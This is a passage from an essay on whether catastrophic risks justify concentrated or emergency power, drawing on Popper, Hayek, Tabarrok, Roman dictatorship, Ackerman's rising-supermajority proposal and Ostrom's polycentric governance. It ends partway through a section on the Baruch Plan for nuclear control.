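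A government that changes only its health insurance can see fairly soon whether costs have gone up. If it changes farming, schools, courts and the currency in the same year and hunger follows, it can't tell which change caused it. Large plans also take decades and hurt many people, so rulers who are determined to finish them have to ignore complaints. Popper thought that even a benevolent dictator would have trouble learning whether his measures worked, because people under an authoritarian government are afraid to complain. Popper therefore thought the important question was how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, a safeguard Hobbes had not included in his account of the sovereign.

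All governments make mistakes, but those mistakes are much harder to correct where critics risk prison. Popper's argument for trial and error is weakest where people may not survive the error. A government can repeal a bad insurance law but can't undo the deaths of billions from a pathogen, which is why Bostrom wanted some powers in place before the danger appears. Popper's advice to fight the most urgent evils first still allows action against such dangers, since nuclear war is about as urgent an evil as there is. But his advice counts against using a world government to do it, because nobody could first try one out on a small scale or compare it with a neighbour that had chosen differently.

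### Who rises to the top

In *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a chapter of his 1944 book *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek disputed the belief that totalitarian regimes had been cruel only because thugs happened to found them. He argued that anyone who wants to impose one plan on a whole society first needs a large, disciplined group of supporters who agree with one another, and he gave three reasons why such a group is unlikely to contain the best people. First, educated people disagree about more things, so a leader who needs uniformity will find it among those with simpler views. Second, the leader can add "the docile and gullible" (quoted by the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank), who lack firm convictions and will adopt ready-made values if they hear them often enough. Third, people seem to agree more easily on hatred of an enemy or envy of the better off than on any positive task.

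Selection continues after the leader has won. The new regime needs people to inform on neighbours, break up families and run prisons. Decent people refuse these jobs or resign, and ambitious people without scruples take them and earn promotion.

The point about education is the weakest part of Hayek's argument. Nearly half of Germany's doctors joined the Nazi party, so education was little protection. Nor are dictators the only leaders who blame an enemy. The Mackinac Center applied Hayek's chapter to Malaysia's prime minister Mahathir Mohamad, who blamed currency traders for his country's troubles, and politicians in most democracies have done something similar. Elections also favour people who enjoy power. But checks on power make cruelty less rewarding, because an official who has to face a court or a free press has reasons to behave that a secret policeman lacks.

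People may abuse power even when the selection process doesn't favor those inclined to abuse it. Hoeft and Mill chose punishers at random, and most still abused the role. If ordinary people do this for small sums, recruiting better officials would not be enough to make an unchecked authority safe.

### A state with no neighbours

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant agreed with Hobbes that states without a common law live in a condition of war. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he granted that a world republic was the rational solution, but he preferred many separate states to a single power that had absorbed the others. He wrote that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that the result would be a "soulless despotism" that destroys the seeds of good and finally collapses into anarchy. He proposed a voluntary federation of independent states instead.

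Kant's claim about distance is much less convincing today. In 1795 an order from Madrid took months to reach Lima, but governments can now reach almost anyone in seconds. Size alone evidently doesn't produce tyranny, since India holds elections among 1.4 billion people while North Korea, with 26 million, is one of the harshest despotisms in the world. But a world state, unlike India, would have no neighbours. Its subjects could not flee abroad, compare their lives with those of foreigners or hope for help from a foreign army. Kant expected despotism on that scale to collapse, but modern surveillance might allow it to last, which would be worse.

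### Tabarrok's argument against the surveillance state

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok applies these older objections to Bostrom's hypothesis. He sets aside the ordinary case for liberty and argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe it is supposed to reduce.

Tabarrok starts from the premise that a state can't police technology for centuries unless it stays in power for centuries, so its rulers will have to put keeping power ahead of their other goals. He borrows the idea from AI safety, where researchers expect systems with very different goals to seek power because power is useful for nearly any goal.

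Such a state would have to crush dissent to stay in power. Tabarrok guesses that at least 15% of humanity would strongly resent and resist it. Under Bostrom's definition, the deaths of 15% of humanity would count as the devastation of civilisation, so a government that killed all its opponents would itself cause that devastation. Tabarrok also expects the rulers to pick scapegoats. The numbers are speculative, and he admits that no past catastrophe has quite reached 15%. Rulers with total surveillance might also need to kill fewer people than earlier dictators did, since they could arrest organisers before a movement formed.

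The next premise is that such rulers would hold back harmless inventions along with dangerous ones. Economic growth creates newly rich groups who demand influence, as merchants and industrialists did when they took power from Europe's feudal landowners. A government that regards any shift in the balance of power as a threat has a reason to prevent growth altogether. Many real autocrats promote growth, but they have to keep up with rival states, and a world government would have no rivals.

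The authority would also want better weapons than anyone else, to conquer the existing states and deter revolts. Bostrom himself suggests that a global authority might keep nuclear weapons in case a country tried to break away. Tabarrok expects the rulers to deliberately search for technologies that could destroy civilization, while stopping everyone else from developing defences. This is plausible, but a world state would at least end the arms races between states that drive much weapons research now. Tabarrok answers that some of the deadliest wars, such as the American Civil War, took place inside a single state.

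The last premise is that a government that can solve a problem does not necessarily want to. Governments could tax carbon or charge drivers for congestion, but few do, and many subsidise fossil fuels and farming instead. The beneficiaries of a subsidy are few and well organised, while the cost to each taxpayer is too small to fight over. A larger state makes this worse because a lobby can gain more without taking more from each person. At a dollar per person per year, it would collect $10 million from a country of 10 million people and $8 billion from the whole world.

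Unlike the premises about dissent, stagnation and weapons, this premise also applies to accountable governments. It gives people a reason to expect less from a world state, whether or not they fear it. The premise is weaker when applied to preventing extinction than to farm policy, because extinction would kill the rulers too. They would have an interest in preventing it, though perhaps not in giving up weapons they believed they could control.

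### What readers replied

Several readers objected in the comments, including one who said that Tabarrok had misread Bostrom, who analyses a surveillance state more than he recommends one. Tabarrok had written as if even a slight belief in the hypothesis required constant surveillance of everyone, but Bostrom says this only of dangers such as a pathogen that one person could use to kill billions. Tabarrok conceded that his wording had been loose, but pointed out that Bostrom also says civilisation would need worldwide real-time surveillance to have a general capacity to deal with such inventions. The concession barely weakens Tabarrok's case, since he thinks the surveillance state would be a mistake even if preventing catastrophe were all that mattered.

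A second commenter questioned whether the powers had to be permanent. The danger may be unusually high for only a limited period, and governments could watch particular activities closely until it passed. If so, the state would not need to hold power for centuries, and Tabarrok's first premise would be much weaker. But somebody would have to declare the danger over, and if that were the rulers' job, declaring it honestly would mean giving up their own powers.

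The same commenter criticised Tabarrok's alternative, which is to speed up invention in the hope that protective technologies arrive in time. Tabarrok imagines an urn with one black ball and one white ball that neutralises it. Drawing one ball at a time brings out the black one first half the time, whereas drawing both at once means people are never unprotected. The commenter replied that a defence has to be put to use as well as invented. An attacker may need to succeed only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach nearly everyone.

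Tabarrok answered that a true antidote is by definition powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger when both arrive together. This supports the claim but leaves open whether such antidotes exist. The reader who defended Bostrom had also argued from a definition, but for the opposite side, saying that a black ball by definition devastates civilisation by default, so masks and vaccines must already have failed. We can't tell from either definition what future inventions will be like.

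The two sides disagree less about practical measures than their argument suggests. Tabarrok accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons and that moderate policing of the riskiest technologies could do some good. Bostrom's immediate recommendations, such as tighter control of DNA synthesis, are examples of such policing.

Oppressive policing might also create the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of those who would destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and the effect might be small even if it is real. Even doubling the number of willing attackers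 would raise the chance of devastation only slightly, by the same reasoning Bostrom applied to halving it.

### Lerner on global governance

The legal scholar Craig Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, objects to the slogan that global threats require global solutions, because each threat hurts some people more than others. People in the Siberian city of Yakutsk, where the average January temperature is −38°C, have little reason to pay taxes to prevent warming. An asteroid striking at random has about a 0.07% chance of hitting Germany directly. It is much more likely to land at sea, where it could cause tsunamis that threaten countries with crowded coasts. Governments facing such different risks will not easily agree to give up sovereignty. But Bostrom gives this difficulty as one reason for wanting a stronger authority, so it can't by itself show that such an authority would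 be harmful.

Lerner's better argument is that independent attempts make success more likely. If ten separate teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. He doubts that fifty people in one organisation would do as well as ten teams of five, because members of a group drift towards the same opinion. The calculation holds only if the teams are truly independent. The space shuttle *Challenger* had several seals on each rocket booster, but cold weather affected all of them in the same way.

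Lerner's arithmetic favours divided authority when one success is enough, as in the search for a cure, but favours a single authority when one failure is enough to cause disaster, as in storing a deadly virus. If ten laboratories each have a 1% chance of releasing the virus, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 10%, so a single laboratory would be safer.

Lerner also asks who the officials of a global body would answer to. A vote needs a clear rule about who may take part, and he thinks talk of "inclusive participation" hides the lack of such a rule. He contrasts such bodies with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, which he credits to clear lines of political accountability. The example is odd, because most members of Congress voted money for the project without knowing what it was for, and Harry Truman received his first full briefing on it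 only after he became president.

There is also a tension in Lerner's paper. He describes global institutions as too shapeless to act decisively, but then warns of a global sovereign armed with modern technology. Both may be true, but of different bodies, because a world government powerful enough to threaten liberty would not be as indecisive as a United Nations committee that can only issue guidelines. Lerner himself cautions against overstating the danger of tyranny, and concedes that in an apocalyptic epidemic a cure would most likely come from central planning.

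### Arguments that could justify any seizure of power

Lerner's global sovereign would have a "crusading faith to save Mankind". In *Galaxy brain resistance*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, writes that "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing". He asks how easily people could use a style of argument to defend something they had already decided on for other reasons, a test that can also be applied to the reasoning behind the sovereign's faith.

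Anyone seeking power can argue that a catastrophe is coming, that only a single authority can stop it, and that he and his friends should therefore take charge. A general can say this about civil war, or a revolutionary party about famine, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they believe it or simply want power. Buterin recommends holding to firm principles that clever reasoning can't override and avoiding incentives that distort judgement. For anyone tempted to take charge, one such principle might be never to take a power that others could not take back.

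But an argument that is easy to abuse may still be correct. A firm rule against unchecked power would forbid such power even in the rare case where everyone would die without it. The argument is also harder to abuse the more specific it is. "Give us power, or civilisation will collapse" can be said on any occasion, but in his story about easily made nuclear weapons, Bostrom specifies what would have to be true and which powers would follow.

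The investor Peter Thiel drew a more sweeping conclusion in four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025. He suggested that someone could win control of the world by talking constantly about nuclear war, climate change or AI and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from the New Testament. Fear of catastrophe can lead people to support world government, as it did Einstein and Russell after Hiroshima. But Thiel's argument does no better on Buterin's test than the argument he attacks, because it can make any precaution, from an arms treaty to a laboratory inspection, look like a step towards tyranny.

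## The case for temporary emergency authority with strict limits

Constitutional dictatorship, the lawful grant of broad but temporary powers, is an old compromise between Hobbes's permanent sovereign and a government that always divides its powers. Its defenders agree with Hobbes that people may need a single commander to survive, and with Popper that they also need protection from bad rulers. Nearly all of these defenders begin with the Roman Republic, which for three centuries appointed a dictator every three or four years on average, none of whom seized the state.

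### How Rome appointed a dictator

The Romans elected new officials every year, led by two consuls who could veto each other. This guarded against a new king but could paralyse the government when an enemy was near. In a crisis the Senate would advise the consuls to appoint a dictator, and the historian Bret Devereaux explains in *Collections* (2022) that the consuls almost always did. If they disagreed about whom to appoint, they drew lots to decide which of them would choose. A consul could name anyone except himself. In 249 BC one consul, angry that the Senate wanted a dictator after his defeat, named a former slave of his. The appointment was valid, but the Romans forced the man to resign.

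Every Roman dictator had a stated task, usually to fight a war. Some instead held elections while the consuls were away, put down unrest or performed religious rites, such as driving a nail into a temple wall. In 216 BC, after Hannibal's army had killed many senators at Cannae, a dictator was appointed only to enrol new ones. By custom a dictator left office when he had finished his task or after six months, whichever came first. Manius Valerius, appointed in 494 BC during a war and a revolt by the common people, defeated the enemy, then urged the Senate to compromise with the rebels and resigned when it refused.

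Devereaux counts about 85 terms as Roman dictator between 501 and 202 BC, served by about 70 men. In *Roman Dictatorship*, the legal theorist Lukas van den Berge counts 88, twelve of them during Hannibal's invasion of Italy.

### Why none of them stayed

Devereaux argues that these dictators lacked the means to overthrow the Republic. The other officials kept their posts and could refuse to cooperate with a dictator who overstayed his term. He could propose a law, but only an assembly of citizens could pass it. The tribunes, who protected ordinary citizens, were outside his authority and by the third century BC could block much of what he did. His soldiers were citizens, and six months gave him little time to win their loyalty away from the state. Resigning early also earned admiration. Cincinnatus gave up the office after 15 days in 458 BC, and Romans still held him up as a model centuries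 later.

Scholars disagree about how much the formal limits mattered. Van den Berge cites the legal historian Marc de Wilde, who found that six of 94 recorded dictators seem to have stayed in office well beyond six months. No surviving source reports a dispute over these longer terms. Van den Berge also cites the political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar, who identified seven dictators whose laws significantly changed the structure of government. In *The Dictator's Trust* (2012), de Wilde argues that moral and religious norms restrained dictators as much as formal rules did. The most important norm was *fides*, the duty to honour a trust, which the Romans also worshipped as a goddess.

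However, custom did not always make Roman officials give up power on time. In *Ab urbe condita*, his history of Rome, Livy describes a speech against Appius Claudius, a censor who refused to leave office when his term ended. The speaker asks who would expect such a man to be content with "a six months' dictatorship", and praises dictators who had resigned within twenty days. Appius kept his post anyway, because three of the tribunes protected him. If de Wilde is right, modern governments will find the Roman system hard to copy, because its six-month limit depended on a sense of honour that they cannot create by law.

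The perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If every dictator had a 1% chance of seizing power, there would still be about a 43% chance that none of the 85 did. About twenty of them hardly tested the system, since they only held elections during the first two wars with Carthage. Livy, the main source for the early cases, wrote more than four centuries after the first of them and chose his stories partly for their moral lessons.

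### Sulla and Caesar

Rome appointed no dictators for about 120 years after 202 BC. During that time it fought most of its wars overseas, under generals who often commanded the same army for years. In 82 BC the general Lucius Cornelius Sulla captured Rome in a civil war. His soldiers killed thousands of prisoners within earshot of a Senate meeting, and he had an official propose a law making him dictator.

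The law gave Sulla the task of reforming the constitution, which no earlier dictator had been given, and set no time limit. He could make laws without a vote, expel senators and ignore the tribunes. Devereaux regards this as a new office with an old name. Sulla resigned after about three years, and his former lieutenants soon undid key parts of his constitution, but his dictatorship was now an example others could follow.

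Julius Caesar took the dictatorship in 49 BC, after marching on Rome with the army he had led in Gaul since 58. He held it by repeated renewal until early 44, when he became dictator for life. A group of senators killed him on 15 March, and Mark Antony then passed a law that made accepting the office punishable by death.

Both men took Rome as commanders before they became dictators, and no legal deadline could have stopped them while their soldiers obeyed them. But Caesar's renewals show that any time limit means little if the person it restrains also controls the extension.

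### Machiavelli's defence

Some writers blamed the office of dictator for Caesar's tyranny because it gave him a respectable title. Machiavelli, in *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, replied that Caesar's power came from his army, and that he could have found another title. He argued that powers ambitious citizens took for themselves had endangered the republic, while those granted lawfully, for a short time and without authority to change the constitution, had done no harm.

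He also thought a republic without such an office was in more danger than one with it. Ordinary procedures are slow because several bodies have to agree. In a sudden crisis, a republic with no lawful shortcut must either obey its laws and fall, or break them to survive. Even if breaking them does good, people get used to it, and someone with worse intentions can later use the same excuse.

Lawful appointment did not by itself prevent tyranny. In the next chapter of the *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius*, Machiavelli considers the Decemvirs, ten men whom the Romans freely elected in the fifth century BC to write new laws, and who became tyrants. The consuls and tribunes always stayed in office under a dictator, but the Romans had suspended them while the ten were in power, so no other official could check the Decemvirs.

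### Rossiter's eleven criteria

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter turned the Roman example into general rules in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), a study of Rome and of emergency government in Germany, France, Britain and the United States. He believed that no government could survive a threat to the nation's life if it ruled out dictatorship entirely. He therefore asked how a democracy could use one and remain a democracy, and proposed eleven criteria:

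| Stage | What Rossiter required |
|---|---|
| Entry | The state and its constitution cannot survive without the emergency regime. The people who will hold the power do not make the decision to create it. The law provides for its end from the start. |
| Use | Every act has a legal basis. Officials restrict rights and change procedures no more than the crisis requires. No measure has permanent effects. The government represents every group that supports the constitution. Officials remain answerable for everything they do. |
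| Exit | The people who hold the power do not decide when it ends. It lasts no longer than the crisis. The government returns as nearly as possible to its earlier form. |

Sulla failed several of these tests, since he arranged his own appointment, accepted no end date and meant his reforms to last. Britain's wartime coalition did much better. It included all the main parties, and its leaders remained answerable to Parliament.

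Most of the criteria depend on a judgement of what a crisis requires, and in practice the government usually makes that judgement. Outsiders can more easily check who made the decision and whether the law provides for the emergency authority to end, and later designs have concentrated on those two points.

### Separating the decision from the power

In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), the political scientists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino stress that in Rome whoever declared an emergency could not use the emergency powers. A consul who appointed a dictator gained a superior, so he had little reason to exaggerate the danger. A modern president who declares an emergency usually gains power. The French constitution lets the president decide whether an emergency exists, what to do about it and when it is over. Charles de Gaulle used this provision in 1961 against an army revolt in Algeria,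 and kept the powers for months after the revolt collapsed.

Few countries would want to replace their leader in the middle of a crisis, as Rome did. The American constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman remarked that a country lucky enough to have a Winston Churchill when it needs him should not push him out. In modern states, the legislature usually declares the emergency instead, and the executive acts. The weakness is that a governing party with a loyal majority can, in effect, grant the powers to its own leaders.

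### Ackerman's rising supermajority

In 2004, governments were detaining terrorism suspects without the evidence a criminal court would require. Ackerman expected more attacks and feared that each would lead to another permanent restriction on liberty. That year he proposed a remedy that builds on the sunset clause, a provision that ends a power on a fixed date unless it is renewed. Under such a clause, supporters of the emergency have to assemble a majority to continue it, instead of opponents having to assemble one to end it.

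Ackerman's addition was to make each renewal harder to win than the one before. The executive could act alone for a week, or two if the legislature was not sitting, and would then need its approval. In a chamber of 100 seats where everyone votes, and where the first approval lasts two months, the scheme would work as follows:

| Period after the first vote | Votes needed | Votes that can end the emergency |
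|---|---:|---:|
| Months 1 and 2 | 51 | 50 |
| Months 3 and 4 | 60 | 41 |
| Months 5 and 6 | 70 | 31 |
| Each later two-month period | 80 | 21 |

A government with 62 loyal seats could maintain an emergency by itself for four months. It would then need eight votes from other parties, and 18 after six months. Ackerman thought the prospect of those later votes would make the executive behave better from the beginning. A government could not let the emergency lapse and start again at 51, because the threshold for a new one would fall only as fast as it had risen.

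South Africa already had a simpler version of Ackerman's scheme. A simple majority of its National Assembly can approve an emergency and extend it once, but any further extension requires 60%. In 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5%, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without votes from other parties. Under Ackerman's scheme, it would have needed 14 more votes at the 70% stage and 54 more at the 80% stage.

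Poland's constitution sets a stricter time limit of 90 days, with a single extension of 60. Ackerman thought this was too strict, because a government still under attack on day 151 would have to either give up its powers or break the law, a choice Machiavelli wanted republics to avoid.

A government that needs its opponents' votes to meet the rising threshold has a new reason to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and give those committees immediate access to every document. After the emergency, an inquiry led by the opposition would have to publish a report within a year.

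The drawback is that 21 members could end an emergency that the other 79 considered essential. Ackerman doubted that they would do so while attacks continued. He conceded that if attacks became too frequent, no legal design would save civil liberties. He also recognised that having emergency procedures already in place might tempt officials to declare more emergencies. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) were more hostile to the fashion for "talk of leaving the Constitution behind" in times of danger.

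The scheme suits temporary dangers. It could not support a thirty-year population policy or the permanent surveillance that Bostrom considered, because no government can count on winning 80 percent of the votes every two months for decades. Anyone who wants concentrated power for such purposes has to defend it as a permanent arrangement.

### Narrow powers prepared in advance

Governments can also reduce the emergency power they need by preparing in advance. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats*, Stasavage (2020) finds that modern powers to rule by decree have not repeated Rome's success, with Weimar Germany the most notorious failure. He is more positive about Taiwan and South Korea, which had prepared for future epidemics after earlier ones. South Korea passed a law after its 2015 outbreak of MERS, a disease related to COVID-19, that let health officials use phone data to trace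 possible cases. Both countries' special powers were temporary, limited to the task and open to review by legislators or judges. Both countries contained the virus early without the lockdowns that many Western governments imposed.

Stasavage would rather have governments invest in prevention than rely on emergency powers, but doubts that voters will reward them for it. American voters tend to reward politicians who spend on disaster relief, but there is no evidence that they reward spending on prevention. When President Gerald Ford launched a national vaccination campaign in 1976 against a flu that turned out to be mild, critics on the left and right attacked him.

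### Schmitt on the exception

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, denied that rules could restrain emergency power. In *Political Theology* (1922) he wrote, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that laws are written for normal conditions, and that nobody can list in advance every danger or the measures it will require. In his view, somebody must therefore decide when normal law no longer applies, and that person cannot be subject to the law he has the power to suspend.

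Schmitt's premise is convincing, but his conclusion does not follow. A constitution can leave the response open and still specify who declares the emergency, how long it lasts and who may end it. In Rome the Senate advised, a consul chose the dictator and the dictator acted, so no one person decided on the exception. Sulla ignored these rules, as Schmitt could answer, but a general with a loyal army can ignore ordinary law too, so the example does not show a defect specific to emergency law.

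The legal theorist Oren Gross starts from the same premise but proposes, in Van den Berge's summary, that officials who think they must break the law in a crisis should do so openly. Citizens could afterwards approve their actions or hold them liable. This keeps bad precedents out of the law, but it relies on a frightened public to judge fairly. Ackerman feared that officials who had presented lawbreaking as a virtue would stir up more panic so they could continue. Van den Berge prefers the Roman approach, in which officials had wide discretion but still owed duties to the public.

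### Posner and Vermeule on law and politics

*The Executive Unbound*, by the American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, argues that the restraints on executives are mostly political. Judges and legislators know less than the executive in a crisis and act more slowly, so they usually defer to it. Presidents hold back because they want to win elections and need the public to believe them. To gain that trust, they may restrain themselves, for instance by appointing members of the other party or inviting an independent inquiry.

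Vermeule (2011) criticized Ackerman in *Self-Defeating Proposals*. If fear makes legislators grant too much power, it may also make them discard any rule meant to stop them. If Congress enacted the rising supermajority requirement as an ordinary statute, a later Congress could repeal it by a simple majority with the president's consent. A constitutional amendment would last longer but would be far harder to pass.

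Defenders of legal limits can reply that law makes political restraint more effective. A scheduled vote obliges the government to explain itself on a known date, and a clear deadline lets ordinary people see when a leader has overstepped. Political restraint also depends on elections and a free press, which emergency powers can suspend, and it offers little protection to unpopular minorities. During the Second World War, the American government interned Japanese Americans with wide public support. The Supreme Court upheld the policy in 1944, however, so the law did not protect them either.

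Evidence from cases where law and politics favor different outcomes could help settle the dispute. If a popular leader gives up emergency powers at a legal deadline, although the public would have let him keep them, the law probably made the difference. If an unpopular leader gives them up without a deadline, politics is the better explanation. Simple comparisons between countries are less useful, because countries that adopt strict limits may already have voters who distrust strong leaders. Narrow votes would be more informative. If governments that win 58 votes when they need 60 surrender their powers, while similar governments with 58 votes keep them under a simple-majority rule, that would be good evidence that the threshold matters.

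One American case shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would endanger troops. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June, and he returned the mills at once. His obedience counts against Schmitt's claim that law cannot bind a leader who believes the nation is in danger. But fewer than a third of Americans approved of Truman at the time, so Posner and Vermeule could say that he was too politically weak to defy the court.

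## The case for solving shared problems without concentrating power

Supporters of polycentric governance think people seldom need a single commander. Defenders of permanent and of temporary authority both think a large enough danger requires one, but they disagree about how long that person should stay in power.

Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the idea of polycentric governance in a 1961 article on American cities. Reformers at the time thought it was chaotic for a metropolitan area to have many separate police forces and water boards, and wanted to merge these agencies. In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom, who was married to Vincent, and her colleagues compared police departments in several cities. They found no large, centralised department that outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. For radio communications and crime laboratories, however, areas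 with only a few providers did better. Polycentric governance therefore allows large authorities, but only for tasks that need them.

### How users govern a commons

Elinor Ostrom then turned to fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation canals. Her team screened more than 500 case studies, and she hoped to find the rules that successful groups had in common. She had to give up, because the rules varied too much. The team counted 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could take, where and when. But groups that had lasted for generations did share some broader features, which failed groups mostly lacked:

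- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more.
- Most of the people affected by the rules can help to change them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users, and they check the state of the resource as well as people's behaviour.
- Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders.
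- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
- Where the resource belongs to a larger system, local bodies work within larger ones.

Michael Cox and two colleagues later reviewed about 100 studies that had tested the list, and two-thirds supported it. In the ten fishing villages, crews might take turns as inspectors and give a first offender only a warning. Lighter fines would be enough because the crews would recognise a neighbour's extra boat more reliably than an official from the capital would.

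The best evidence comes from Nepal. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom, Burger and colleagues compared 97 irrigation systems run by farmers with 21 run by the government. They measured how intensively farmers used the land, where 100% means one full season of crops a year. At the far end of the canals, where water is scarcest, farmer-run systems reached 237% and government systems 182%. Government ownership still had a negative effect after they allowed for size, slope, income differences and other water sources. At Chiregad, engineers replaced five farmer-built systems with one modern system, but did not study the rules the farmers had used. The new system never reliably supplied more than two of the villages.

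Outside rules can even do harm. The economist Juan-Camilo Cardenas and two colleagues had Colombian villagers play a game about cutting wood in a shared forest. Some groups could talk between rounds but had no rule. Others had a rule that set the ideal amount, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection and a fine for taking too much. The groups with the rule took more wood than those that could talk.

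### Where self-government breaks down

Ostrom never claimed that users always succeed. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) lists five conditions that make success easier: users can easily monitor the resource, circumstances change slowly, people meet often, users can keep outsiders out, and they support enforcement. Few places meet all five. Trees are easier to monitor than fish, for example, and in laboratory games, strangers who can't communicate take far too much.

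Global problems fail most of these tests. Eight billion people cannot meet, and nobody can exclude a country from the atmosphere. Treaties need the consent of each government that joins, so a government can hold out for special privileges. Ostrom and colleagues also point out that there is only one globe to experiment with. If ten lakes have ten sets of rules, a bad rule ruins one lake and the other nine groups learn from it. With a single atmosphere, or a virus that could kill everyone, there may be no chance to try again after a serious error.

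A central authority doesn't necessarily manage large resources better. Canada took control of the waters within 200 miles of its coast in 1977, then allowed generous catches of northern cod until the stock collapsed. Dietz and colleagues blame bad information. Officials treated several distinct populations as one stock and ignored inshore fishermen, who were catching ever-smaller fish and doubted the official estimates.

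### The Montreal Protocol

Countries have protected the ozone layer, a global commons, without a world government. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve CFC use over about a decade. They soon strengthened it to require a complete phase-out.

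A country could normally profit by staying out of a treaty to limit CFCs and selling them to everyone else. The Montreal Protocol removed most of that profit by forbidding members to trade in CFCs with non-members. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply, and from 1991 richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones convert their factories. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and they could also make substitutes. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed regulation for years but announced in 1988 that it would stop making them.

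The treaty does include a little central power. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the phase-out of a chemical it already covers, and the decision binds even those who voted against it, although in practice members have decided by consensus. The power covers one group of chemicals, and any country can withdraw. On the four questions about authority, this arrangement is much closer to a fisheries board than to a world government.

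Before 1987, ozone-depleting chemicals were building up in the atmosphere faster than carbon dioxide. The increase slowed by the early 1990s and then stopped. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their level over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the hole appeared. It cites a 2022 assessment that expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by around 2066 over Antarctica and 2040 over most of the world. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes newer research suggesting that space debris and emissions from industrial raw materials could delay recovery by up to ten years.

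The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of success. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and covered 10.5 million square miles at its peak, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The American weather agency NOAA (2026) attributed the greater ozone loss to the weather and considered the long-term recovery still on track.

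Monitoring has also exposed cheating without international inspectors having to enter factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

Ozone was an unusually easy problem, however. Only a few companies made CFCs, and they could sell the replacements, whereas almost every business burns fossil fuels. Some of those replacements turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty in 2016 to phase them down as well. The WMO counts 164 parties to that amendment and expects it to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. This is a large benefit, but it doesn't show that the same method would work for coal.

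### Smallpox

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to eradicate it, the disease still infected at least 10 million people a year. WHO could not give orders to any country. It set standards, tested vaccines, lent experts and tracked cases, while national health services did most of the work and paid about two-thirds of the roughly $300 million cost. The Soviet Union, which had proposed eradication in 1958, donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States sent money and epidemiologists, despite the Cold War.

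The original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80% of every population. In December 1966, William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, had too little vaccine to do that. He asked missionaries by radio which villages had cases, then vaccinated people there and in the places where the virus would probably spread next. The outbreak ended even though his team had vaccinated only a minority of the region's people.

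This method, surveillance followed by ring vaccination, suited smallpox well. Patients have a visible rash and rarely infect anyone before they fall ill. The vaccine can protect people a few days after exposure, and no animal carries the virus. Countries also had little reason to cheat, because nobody profits from smallpox. The United States soon saved far more by no longer vaccinating its own people than it had spent on the campaign.

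Dispersed authority did not prevent coercion. In India, more than 100,000 health workers searched house to house for smallpox, and the campaign paid rewards for reports of cases and posted guards at infected homes. The historian Paul Greenough documented vaccinators in India and Bangladesh between 1973 and 1975 who broke into houses and held down people who refused. Lawrence Brilliant, an American doctor on the campaign, described a night raid on the home of Mohan Singh, a tribal leader in Bihar. Singh fought the vaccinators because he believed that only God could decide who fell ill, but when they had finished, he offered them food as his guests.

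It is hard to tell whether the campaign needed such force. A single missed case could restart an epidemic, so the last people to refuse endangered everyone else. But fear of vaccinators gives families a reason to hide the sick, and ring vaccination depends on finding them. Greenough also warned that resentment could damage later vaccination programmes. Somalia had the last natural case of smallpox in October 1977, and WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

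### The Baruch Plan and what replaced it

Governments came closest to creating a central authority when they tried to control nuclear weapons. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and would license and inspect other nuclear activities. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

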